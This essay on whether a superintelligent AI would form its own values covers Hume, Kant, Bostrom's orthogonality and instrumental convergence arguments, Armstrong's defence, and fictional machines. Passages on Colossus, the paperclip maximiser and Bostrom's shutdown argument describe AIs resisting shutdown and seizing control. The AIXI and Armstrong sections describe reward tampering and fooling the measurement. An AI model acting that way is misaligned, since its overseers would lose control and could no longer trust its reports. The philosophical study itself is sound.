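# Whether a superintelligent system would form its own values from its intelligence

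## What it means for a machine to form its own values

Whether a superintelligent machine would form its own values depends on how a mind's capability is linked to what it wants. Many people have long expected that a capable enough machine would develop values of its own. They think that even if engineers built it for a narrow job, it would work out for itself what was worth doing and do that instead. Some of them hope the machine would be wise, and others fear it would be hostile. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute this expectation, and much of the dispute depends on what "intelligence" and "its own values" mean.

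### Intelligence, goals and values

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including science, social skill and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community achieves things that no single scientist could, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

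Many people would refuse to call a mind wise unless it also wanted good things, so a narrower notion than "general wisdom" works better for questions about motives. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. This instrumental intelligence is the same skill whether a driver uses it to find the quickest way to a hospital or a bank robber uses it to find the quickest way out of town.

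Instrumental intelligence also requires less than what some philosophers call "rationality". Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could still be flawlessly efficient at arranging to have a painful operation on a Tuesday.

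An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone, because they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. For most parents, their child's wellbeing is a final goal. People can also acquire new final goals. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child without much liking children, and who correctly predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Whether a goal is final depends on how the agent values it, so money can be an instrumental goal for most people and a final goal for a miser.

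Here, values are the standing preferences an agent uses to rank outcomes and actions. They include moral values, but also a preference for quiet streets over noisy ones. Saying that a machine has values therefore does not imply that its values are good.

A utility function represents such a ranking by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose someone's utility function gives 5 to a sandwich for lunch, 3 to soup and 0 to nothing. If the sandwich shop is open only half the time, and there is no time to go anywhere else, then walking there is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 on average. Soup that is sure to be available is worth 3, so this person should have the soup. No utility function can represent preferences that go in a circle, such as preferring soup to salad, salad to a sandwich and a sandwich to soup.

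### Three meanings of "its own values"

People who say that a machine might develop its own values can mean at least three different things.

- **Unintended values** are values that the makers did not mean the system to have. Two doctors raise a daughter to love medicine, and she loves football.
- **Reasoned values** are values that the system reached by thinking. Someone reads an argument about animal suffering, finds it convincing, and begins to care about animals.
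- **Endorsed values** are values that the system would still approve of after reflecting on them. Many smokers fail this test with respect to cigarettes: they want one, and on reflection they wish they didn't.

An old story about image recognition shows how what a program learns can differ from what its engineers intended. The philosopher Michael Wheeler retells it in *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, though he says it "allegedly" happened and describes no documented case. Engineers wanted a program that could tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most of their training photographs of enemy tanks happened to show cloudy skies, and most of those of friendly tanks showed clear skies, so the program learned to tell cloudy skies from clear ones.

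The program in the story only sorts pictures, which is not yet valuing anything. If somebody connected it to a vehicle that drives towards whatever the program labels as friendly, the vehicle would seek out fine weather, though no engineer intended this. It would then have an unintended value, if something this minimal counts as a value. The value would not be reasoned, because the vehicle did not reason its way to the view that sunshine is worth pursuing. Nor would it be endorsed, because the vehicle cannot reflect on what it pursues.

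A value can also be someone's own even if others instilled it. A person whose parents raised them to be honest may examine honesty as an adult and keep it. Bostrom observed in the 2003 paper that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could quite well have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to "liberate" itself. If such a mind reflected on that goal and approved of it, the goal would be its own in the endorsed sense, even though its designers had put it there. Rebellion is therefore a poor test of whether a machine's values are its own, since a machine may depart from its design because of a fault or keep to it after reflection.

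How much ownership would the frightening scenario need, the one in which a superintelligence pursues goals of its own at humanity's expense? Wheeler starts from the work of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who treats autonomy as a matter of degree, along three scales:

- how far the system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour;
- how far those mechanisms arise within the system, without an outside designer imposing them;
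- how far the system can reflect on them and change them.

Wheeler illustrates the middle scale with a 1987 computer simulation of flocking. Each virtual bird keeps some distance from its neighbours, doesn't stray too far from them, and matches their speed. These three rules produce a flock that steers round obstacles, although none of the rules is about flocks. The tank program would get some points for experience but none for reflection.

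Wheeler thinks that a machine could score high on all three scales and still not be fully autonomous. It would also have to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of evidence, and explaining what makes the plan its own would require a theory of the self. This account of autonomy is plausible, but it is less convincing as a threshold for danger. A sufficiently powerful fine-weather vehicle could do a great deal of harm without a plan of life, and Wheeler too regards systems with much milder autonomy, such as self-driving cars and weapons, as arguably the more pressing concern.

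### Hume and Kant on reason and motive

Reasoned values are the doubtful case, because philosophers have never agreed that reasoning can produce a final goal.

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. For Hume, reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Learning that one thing causes another likewise doesn't move someone who is indifferent to both. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" because it only directs the actions that desire motivates. Reason can still end a desire that rests on a mistake, as when a man who longs for a fruit learns that it tastes bad. When people feel that reason has overruled a desire,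 Hume thinks a calm desire, such as kindness to children, has overcome a violent one, and they have mistaken its calmness for reason. Hume may not have held strictly that reason cannot motivate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* notes that elsewhere in the *Treatise* he seems to say plainly that beliefs about future pleasure and pain can cause passions. That exception would apply only to a mind that pleasure and pain already affect. If Hume is right, a machine could learn every fact there is without acquiring a new final goal from the facts alone. Bostrom accordingly counts Hume as support, though not as a necessary premise, for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

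Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), gave reason a much larger part. What distinguishes a rational being, for Kant, is that it sets itself ends, and an end that came from reason alone would hold for every rational being, human or otherwise. Kant thought there was such an end: rational beings themselves, whom one must never treat merely as means. Setting an end differs from having a desire. To will something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains, is to commit oneself to it, whereas a desire is something one merely finds oneself with. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2012), in *Introduction to the Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, brings out the difference with two people who both help someone in need. One helps because he enjoys helping. The other helps because she thinks that the needs of others make a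 claim on her. Both have the same purpose, but only she adopted it because she took it to be required. Kant's position is not a forecast, however. Korsgaard stresses that the moral law is supposed to move people insofar as they are rational, and that people who ignore it no more refute it than people with contradictory beliefs refute logic. A mind could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack reason in Kant's sense, so even a convinced Kantian has to ask which kind of mind the engineers have built. (Whether there are moral truths for a machine to discover, and whether discovering them would motivate it, are further disputes.)

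### Possible, likely and good

A single example would show that a brilliant surgeon can be cruel. Whether brilliant surgeons are likely to be cruel depends on who applies to medical school and what the training does to them. Whether it would be good if they were cruel is a separate question that no survey of surgeons can answer.

People often confuse three questions about a superintelligence's goals. The first is whether a superintelligence with a given goal is possible, and philosophical argument can answer much of this question. The second is which goals are likely given how people actually build such systems, which depends on facts about engineering. The third is whether the resulting goals would be good, which is a question for ethics.

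Bostrom's thesis concerns what is logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. A superintelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay is conceivable, but this does not establish whether any laboratory will produce one. Predicting an actual system's goals requires knowing how it was made. If its designers know how to install a lasting goal, the system will probably pursue the goal they chose. If engineers make it by copying a particular human brain into software, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them.

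Bostrom sets questions of goodness aside when predicting behaviour, because a system can fall well short of moral or rational standards and still be very powerful. It is easy to confuse judging a goal with predicting behaviour. For example, someone might argue that a superintelligence would never turn the world into paperclips because that would be a stupid thing to want. This uses a judgement about the goal to predict what will exist. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that such a paperclip-maker will be built because someone has shown that it is possible.

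### How developers train a language model

For present-day AI, the answer to the question of likelihood depends largely on how developers train language models. They start with an enormous collection of text and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable numerical settings. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings to give a higher probability to the one that actually came next. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including text by people with every sort of value. Developers then train it further to answer and act in ways they prefer, partly by giving it examples to imitate and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or another program scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the settings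 so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. No one types a final goal or a utility function into the network at any stage. Developers choose the texts, the examples and the scoring, and any standing preferences the model ends up with come from these, much as the rule about clouds came from the photographs.

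## Machine minds with their own goals in fiction and philosophy

Long before language models existed, writers imagined machines with their own goals and had to decide where those goals came from. Their answers are a better way to sort the stories than whether the machine is good or evil. Some machines become conscious and want power. Others carry an assigned task further than anyone meant, lose interest in human affairs, or look after people because they are much wiser than humans. Philosophers have added a machine that only ever wants paperclips.

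### Robots that want to be masters

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Its robots are workers made of artificial flesh in an island factory. In the first act they are intelligent but want nothing. When a visitor, Helena, objects that they are so intelligent, one of the managers agrees but adds, "They've no will of their own." He thinks paying them would be pointless because nothing pleases them, so they would have nothing to buy. The general manager offers to have his secretary, Sulla, cut open to prove that she is a robot, and she doesn't mind.

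Ten years later a robot called Radius smashes the statues in Helena's house and refuses to work. He has a better brain than the other robots, and Helena had put him in charge of the library so he could read everything. He tells her that he knows everything for himself and doesn't want a master, then that he wants to be master over people. Soon the robots kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

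Čapek's characters disagree about why the robots revolted. Dr Gall, who runs the factory's experiments, confesses that he secretly changed how he made some of them. Helena had asked him to, hoping that robots would not hate people if they were more human. The business manager points out that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in a million, and blames the sheer number of robots made. After the massacre, Radius tells the last man that the robots had learnt everything and could do everything, so they had to take over. He cites history to argue that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate.

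If Radius is right, knowledge and ability are enough to produce a will to rule. Gall's explanation implies that something more is needed, because the robots were intelligent for years without wanting anything, and Radius became rebellious only after Gall altered his design. This explanation fits the play better. Gall had also set out to give the robots pain, so that they would stop breaking their fingers in the machinery, and Radius trembles when Gall describes the mill that grinds up faulty robots, whereas Sulla had faced it calmly. Gall altered only a few hundred robots, but this is less of a problem for his explanation than the business manager thinks, since Radius, at least, leads the others.

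Philosophers have since described what a revolt like this one would require. Wheeler thinks that a fully autonomous machine would need its own plan of life, and that such an agent has "pro-attitudes", meaning the things it approves of, admires or prefers. It plans its life by them and takes in new ones as it learns. Radius does roughly this when he reads history, comes to admire mastery and acts accordingly. But the account doesn't explain why his reading would lead him to admire mastery rather than something else.

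### A task that grows into a government

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer called Colossus irrevocable control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two computers begin with simple multiplication and soon share a language that no human can follow. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link in time for Colossus to stop one missile, but the other destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The computers merge and take control of the world.

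Colossus justifies all this by pointing to its original job. RetroZap's *Colossus*, a fan site's account of the film, quotes it as saying, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." Cynthia C. Scott, reviewing the film for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, accepts this explanation, reasoning that people start wars, so a machine that has to guarantee peace must be able to control them. On this reading, Colossus never acquires a new final goal but sees much better than its makers what the old one requires.

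In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom states the assumption behind this reading, which he calls instrumental convergence. He argues that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. A machine whose goal is to prevent war cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even if it does not value survival for its own sake.

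Others interpret the film differently. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the computer "develops ambitions of its own". An academic essay on the film, also called *Colossus*, suggests that the two computers are rebelling against their "parents", as young people did in the 1960s, and attributes the drive for power to sentience.

One way to test these readings would be for Dr Forbin, the computer's designer, to prove to Colossus that permanent peace would follow if it switched itself off. If Colossus wanted only peace, it would agree, so a refusal would show that it had other ambitions. Nobody in the film makes this offer, and Colossus's closing speech fits either reading. It promises to solve famine and disease, which goes beyond preventing war, though hungry countries may also be more likely to fight. It predicts that people will come to love it, which sounds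 like vanity. But in a line that *Evil AI @ The Movies* quotes, it also expects them to defend it out of self-interest, and their support would mean fewer revolts.

### Minds that lose interest in people

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, first published in Polish in 1973, Stanisław Lem imagined a military computer that stops caring about the military. Lem tells its history in the foreword to an invented book of the year 2047. The foreword says that early computers were like insects, because they obeyed programs they could not question. By the eightieth generation, preparing a computer for work was more like bringing up a child. Besides teaching it many facts, the engineers had to instil the national interest, the principles of the US Constitution and obedience to the President.

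The engineers build these values into the machine's structure, as evolution built urges into humans, instead of teaching them the way people learn ethics. Their reason is that a man who can change his philosophy of life still can't abolish his sex drive by deciding to. An invented professor, Eldon Patch, warns that even this will fail. Past what he calls the "axiological threshold" (axiology is the theory of value), a computer can question every principle its makers instilled, and if it can't defy an order openly, it will find a way round it. The authorities carry on regardless. Their later machine, Golem XIV, finds the military's demands inconsistent and loses interest in war. It lectures humans about their place in evolution instead, and eventually stops talking to them for reasons nobody knows.

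The assumption here is that a strong enough intellect can free itself from any value, however deeply someone built it in. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig came close to this view in a 2020 paper, arguing that a machine with a general understanding of the world might well revise its final goals.

Getting rid of old values does not provide new ones, however. A mind that had questioned away everything it cared about would have no reason to give lectures or keep asking questions. Lem seems to have seen this, and described curiosity as the one trait Golem shares with humans. If that curiosity is a by-product of how Golem's makers bred and educated it, then it is an unintended value, in the terms used earlier, rather than a reasoned one, and it keeps the machine thinking after its patriotism has gone.

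Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) turns a similar departure into a love story. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She develops quickly, admits that she is also in love with 641 other people, and leaves with the other operating systems for a place she can't explain to him. Theodore has become too small a part of her life, though she doesn't reject her old attachments as Golem does. Viewers accept this easily because they have seen people outgrow their partners and home towns. But children give up dolls partly because adolescence brings new interests, not just because they have become better at reasoning. An operating system doesn't go through adolescence, so Samantha's new interests need some other explanation.

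### Wise guardians

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, enormously intelligent machines called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds where people live. The people need no money and do more or less as they like. The Minds could manage without them, but mostly seem to enjoy having them around.

In his 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks explained that other AIs design the Culture's AIs, within broad limits, to want to live, to experience things and to understand. Their designers therefore chose at least some of the Minds' motives, although readers may conclude that the Minds are kind because they are so intelligent.

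In the 2003 paper that defined superintelligence, Bostrom separates moral reasoning from motivation. He writes that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thought, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. Its skill at moral reasoning might lead someone to ask it for moral advice, but would not be enough to justify putting it in charge, because a machine could be an excellent judge of what is kind without wanting to be kind.

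Some philosophers hope to build a guardian by giving a self-improving machine the goal of serving humanity. Pär Segerdahl, who edits The Ethics Blog at a Swedish research centre for bioethics, compares such a machine to a god that actually answers prayers. In his description, it would keep finding cleverer ways to help and would probably learn to prevent earthquakes eventually. Segerdahl points out that this hope and the best-known nightmare both depend on the machine's goal staying fixed however intelligent it becomes.

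### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom introduced the paperclip-making machine in a 2003 paper, in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Under the heading that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, he wrote that it seems perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team produces such a machine by making a mistake in designing its goals.

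The paperclip story has grown longer as people have retold it, and The Ethics Blog gives a full version. Someone builds a self-improving machine whose final goal is to make ordinary paperclips. At first it gets better at making them. Then the wire runs out, and it learns to turn the earth's other resources into paperclips. People try to stop it before it destroys the planet, so it learns to destroy humanity. After using up the planet, it travels into space and starts turning the universe into paperclips.

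The machine in this story takes metal to make more paperclips, and it removes people who might switch it off because being switched off would mean making fewer. It does this without becoming angry or deciding that humans are its enemies. A superintelligence could act this way even if it fully understood that the factory's owner wanted only a modest supply of paperclips, because its goal is to make paperclips, not to please the owner.

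The example depends heavily on the words "as many as possible", since a machine whose goal was to fill one box with paperclips would have much less reason to dismantle the planet. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom makes the absence of a limit explicit by imagining an AI that maximises the number of paperclips in its "future lightcone", the region of space and time that its actions could affect.

The paperclip example was meant to show that a system can be highly intelligent without having human motives, or even sensible ones. Paperclips illustrate this well because nobody would think it worthwhile to fill the universe with them. In 2012 Bostrom added a separate claim about engineering, that an AI with a simple goal like this would be easier to create than one with humanlike values.

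Bostrom expected a general superintelligence to show initiative and make its own plans, and thought it would be more like an autonomous agent than a tool. The paperclip maximiser has this independence in choosing how to pursue its goal, but not in choosing the goal itself, and it does not seek that freedom. On Scott's reading, Colossus is the same sort of machine, but with a goal that people happen to share.

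### Bug-eyed monsters and the space of minds

Many fictional machines want power, freedom or love, even though a mind could want paperclips instead. Bostrom attributes this to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. People do the same in everyday life when they complain that the car didn't want to start.

Bostrom borrows an illustration from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently assumed that a giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky doubts that the artist asked what the monster would want. In his account, the artist treated attractiveness as a fact about the woman that any observer, including the monster, would notice.

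The same mistake is easy to make about goals. People who think freedom is worth having may assume that a clever machine would recognize its value and want it too, without considering whether anything about the machine would lead it to want freedom.

Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds to show how little human experience can tell us about machine minds. The brains of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had the same layers, types of neuron and chemistry, even though the two seem about as different as people can be. An observer who saw the brains side by side might not know which was whose. In the space of all possible minds, Arendt and Hill are close neighbours, and the whole human race is a small cluster around them. People think the differences between them are huge because they have only ever compared humans with other humans.

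An alien might be more like us than an AI. An alien produced by evolution would probably care about food, injury, predators and offspring, and one from a social species might resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that such minds might easily avoid some human errors while making mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make".

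The charge of anthropomorphism applies to some of these cases more than others. It applies to the critic who sees teenage rebellion in two missile computers, and to Samantha in *Her*, who grows apart from Theodore as a human partner might. It applies only partly to *R.U.R.*, because Gall deliberately made his robots more human, and hardly at all to the paperclip maximiser.

However, the space of minds shows only what is possible, and engineers don't choose from it at random. A machine that learned from an enormous amount of human writing might be closer to Arendt and Hill than a machine that started with only a rule for counting paperclips. Researchers would have to study such machines to find out, and calling the idea anthropomorphic does not refute it.

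### Projecting the machine

The paperclip maximiser may also involve a projection. According to The Ethics Blog, Totschnig objects that philosophers took the programmed machines they knew, each with one fixed task in one narrow field, and imagined one becoming all-powerful without otherwise changing. A self-driving car's goal is to bring its passenger safely to a destination, and Totschnig thinks this goal loses its meaning outside road traffic. On this view, a goal of this kind would stop making sense long before the machine had converted the universe into paperclips, so the rigid maximiser is inconceivable.

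Totschnig is right that the maximiser looks like an old-fashioned program. Someone who knew AI through present-day language models, which nobody programs with a final goal, might not have thought first of a machine with a single fixed purpose. But Bostrom's example does not depend on that older picture, because he stipulated a general superintelligence with an arbitrary goal, not a factory controller that had escaped its factory. Some goals also keep their meaning in new settings better than the car's does. "Safely to the destination" means little in deep space, whereas a paperclip on Mars is still recognisably a paperclip, although it may be unclear whether a piece of bent wire counts as one when there is no paper left to clip.

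Segerdahl accepts that Totschnig has made an important point about goals and meaning, but charges Totschnig in turn with projecting a self-image onto AI, though a more flattering one. Totschnig expects a truly general AI to reconsider its final goals self-critically as it learns about the world, which is how many people like to think of themselves. Segerdahl suspects that the whole discussion rests on an unspoken rule that we should imagine future AI by projecting the right picture of ourselves onto it, and asks whether we should reconsider that goal too.

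## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Totschnig expects a truly general intelligence to reconsider a goal like making paperclips. Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that it need not. In "The Superintelligent Will" he introduces the thesis with an imaginary graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a logically possible agent. He calls these "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He then states the thesis more carefully, saying that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. The graph is only an illustration, since goals have no natural order along an axis.

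Bostrom qualifies the thesis in three ways. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to play a part in how the agent makes decisions, so engraving "cure the sick" on a robot's casing does not give the robot that goal. Connecting a goal to every decision takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, an intelligent mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Limits on memory and processing power matter less as minds become more capable, so for a superintelligence the main exceptions are goals about its own intelligence.

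### One planner with two utility functions

Suppose a planning program runs a factory that can make paperclips or medicine. It has three plans and predicts their results correctly.

| Plan | Paperclips | Patients cured |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 50 |

If the planner's utility function counts paperclips, plans A, B and C score 100, 40 and 0, and the planner picks A. If the function counts cured patients, they score 0, 30 and 50, and it picks C. If the function multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of cured patients, they score 0, 1,200 and 0, and it picks B. The part of the program that predicts results and finds the highest score is the same in all three cases.

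A planner that is worse at prediction might overlook a wire supplier and expect only 30 paperclips from A, and underestimate the medicine and expect only 20 cures from C. If its forecasts for B are still right, B looks best whether it counts paperclips (40 against 30 and 0) or patients (30 against 0 and 20). With correct forecasts, the paperclip planner switches to A and gets 100 paperclips instead of 40, while the medical planner switches to C and cures 50 patients instead of 30. Better prediction improves both results and makes the planners choose differently, but no forecast, however accurate, determines which column a planner counts.

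The example assumes that the forecasts and the utility function are separate parts of the program, and some critics reject that assumption for real minds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory builds the separation in from the start, whereas evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is true of animals, and something like it would be true of the planner. If it had to choose what to study, the paperclip version would learn about wire and the medical version about disease. But in these cases values influence knowledge, and to refute Bostrom a critic would have to show that enough knowledge settles a mind's values. Bostrom's thesis also doesn't require the "absolute separation" that the paper attributes to it. It requires only that some possible mind could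 become very capable without its goal changing.

### If Hume was wrong

Bostrom could easily defend the orthogonality thesis if Hume were right that beliefs alone never motivate, but many philosophers reject Hume's view. Some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, might motivate anyone who holds them. If greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, a superintelligence would presumably acquire these too, and would then have certain goals whether or not its designers had chosen them. John Danaher, who writes the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, calls this the motivating belief objection. *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, reprints Danaher's assessment of Bostrom's three replies.

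Bostrom first suggests that a strong enough standing desire could outweigh the motivation a belief supplies. In the factory example, suppose the planner wants paperclips, at one point each, and then comes to believe that patients matter. If this belief adds one point per cure, the plans score 100, 70 and 50, and the planner still picks A. If it adds three points per cure, they score 100, 130 and 150, and the planner switches to C. The reply works only if motivating beliefs are fairly weak. Danaher expects a staunch moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover, to insist that they are overwhelming. One member of the reading group objected instead that Bostrom was drawing a trivial distinction, because a theory on which beliefs motivate only weakly is nearly Hume's theory.

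Second, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at getting what one wants, which may not require true beliefs about everything. Danaher compares this with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution rewards survival, which false beliefs can sometimes promote. He grants that engineers would presumably build AIs to seek the truth, but thinks Bostrom's claim is still hard to defeat, because it requires only that high intelligence need not bring true beliefs in the areas we care about. For example, a machine could know all of chemistry and have no moral beliefs. This is the best of the three replies, although it fits awkwardly with Bostrom's suggestion in 2003 that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at moral thinking. To keep both, Bostrom would have to say that a mind can reason superbly about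 morality without forming the kind of moral belief that motivates.

Bostrom's last suggestion is a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. A theory about how beliefs produce desires would not apply to such a mind. Danaher finds it hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as corresponding to a belief. The argument also assumes most of what Bostrom set out to defend, because he adds the condition that engineers could make such a system pursue any given final goal.

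Danaher concludes that people should proceed for now "as if" the thesis were true, because the philosophy is uncertain and the risks may be large. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it gives no further reason to believe the thesis.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Some readers will still feel that a mind with a foolish enough goal cannot be fully rational. Bostrom can agree, since a mind may be irrational without being unintelligent. Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference may be an example. He does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, though he minds it as much as anyone when the Tuesday arrives.

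Suppose a man doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, but minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. A dentist offers him an agonising treatment on Tuesday for £50 or a painless one on Wednesday for £60, and he books Tuesday to save £10. If he is clever, he will foresee that he will want to cancel on Tuesday morning, so he will pay in advance and ask for no refunds. He is good at getting what he prefers, so anyone who thinks he has made a terrible choice is criticising his preferences.

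Bostrom extends the point to morality. Even if there were objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them, he argues that an agent might plan flawlessly but lack some other faculty needed to understand them. A philosopher could call this agent irrational, but that would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about intelligence in the narrow sense.

Yudkowsky responds to the objection that Bostrom wins here by choosing a convenient definition. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for the AI Alignment Forum, he argues that definitions don't matter much when the question is what a machine can do. A machine that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, is just as powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent. A more serious objection is that an agent without the extra faculty might also be worse at planning. Parfit's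 man doesn't settle this, because he is an invented character whose only oddity concerns one day of the week, and Parfit could make him as competent as he liked.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong wrote the most systematic defence of the thesis, *General Purpose Intelligence*, while he was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient could hardly have become efficient. Nor could an agent function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex, and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

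**Agents that could exist.** Armstrong starts with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow from each possible action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Computable approximations exist, but they need impractical amounts of computing power.

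AIXI will maximise any reward signal it is given. It would pursue a signal that rises with the number of paperclips as skilfully as one that rises with the number of cures, and its skill is unlimited in both cases. However, it pursues the signal itself, so if the reward came from a camera that counted paperclips, AIXI might do best by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. Yudkowsky similarly argues that AIXI-tl, a computable version, can have goals only about its own sensory data, and that engineers could not easily adapt it to pursue a goal such as creating large diamonds. Armstrong sets problems of measurement aside, so this part of his argument applies better to reward signals than to states of the world.

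To get from AIXI to agents that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like being the job of designing one. With its unlimited resources, it would design the best possible real-world agent for its own goal. The designer is impossible, but if its design would work, then the agent it designed is possible. Someone who thinks that no efficient real-world agent could have a particular goal must therefore accept some strange consequences:

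- this unlimited designer would fail to produce one;
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources;
- no course of rewards could train such an agent, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one;
- a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve the goal could not do so itself.

Armstrong thinks the last of these contradicts nearly everything we know about human nature. He grants that the items all follow from the original denial, so they are not independent arguments. He lists them to show how much that denial commits someone to.

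Armstrong's example of a human society shows that intelligence can serve a pointless goal, but he needs a further argument to show that a mind could have that goal as its own. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people filled a desert with paperclips, they would do it well, but their final goal would be to survive. Armstrong uses a loose test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The threatened society would pass that test, but filling the desert would not be its final goal if that means wanting something for its own sake.

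Armstrong assumes that people can build AIs about as capable as an average person, and asks how much choice they would have over the AIs' goals. If the design has a separate utility function, as the factory planner does, the builders can replace it. For other designs, he points to the range of human motives, including those of religious saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He thinks that if any human has ever had a certain goal, we could build an AI with a similar one, if necessary by copying that person's brain into software.

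Armstrong then tries to extend the argument beyond human goals by using threats. A person held at gunpoint might push buttons in any order the gunman likes, and would be no less intelligent for doing so. Armstrong proposes building both roles into one machine. A simple program measures progress towards some goal and punishes the rest of the system when progress is poor. The rest of the system is as intelligent as a person and cares mainly about avoiding punishment, so the machine as a whole would pursue whatever the program measures. This might work at human level, although the intelligent part could soon start looking for ways to fool the measurement, as a resourceful employee paid by results would.

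Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligent agents that we could build, because whatever process produces a superintelligence might be unable to give it certain goals. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we build could have. Under "convergence", all our superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals.

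Armstrong's case against convergence relies on what the builders of a superintelligence would do. Suppose they want paperclips and know that their creation might drift towards another goal. They would try hard to prevent this, since it would mean fewer paperclips. Convergence requires that they fail every time, even though they know about the danger and a superintelligence that wants paperclips is possible. Armstrong also asks why accidents in development should narrow the range of goals and not widen it. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He is less confident about incompleteness, and admits that some goals might be possible in theory but out of reach for us.

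Armstrong also argues from the possibility of an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI that wants paperclips could ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that yields the most paperclips. Together, the two would act as a superintelligence with that goal. To reject this argument, a critic has to claim that nobody could build an Oracle, or that superhuman prediction would stop working when somebody used it for the wrong purpose.

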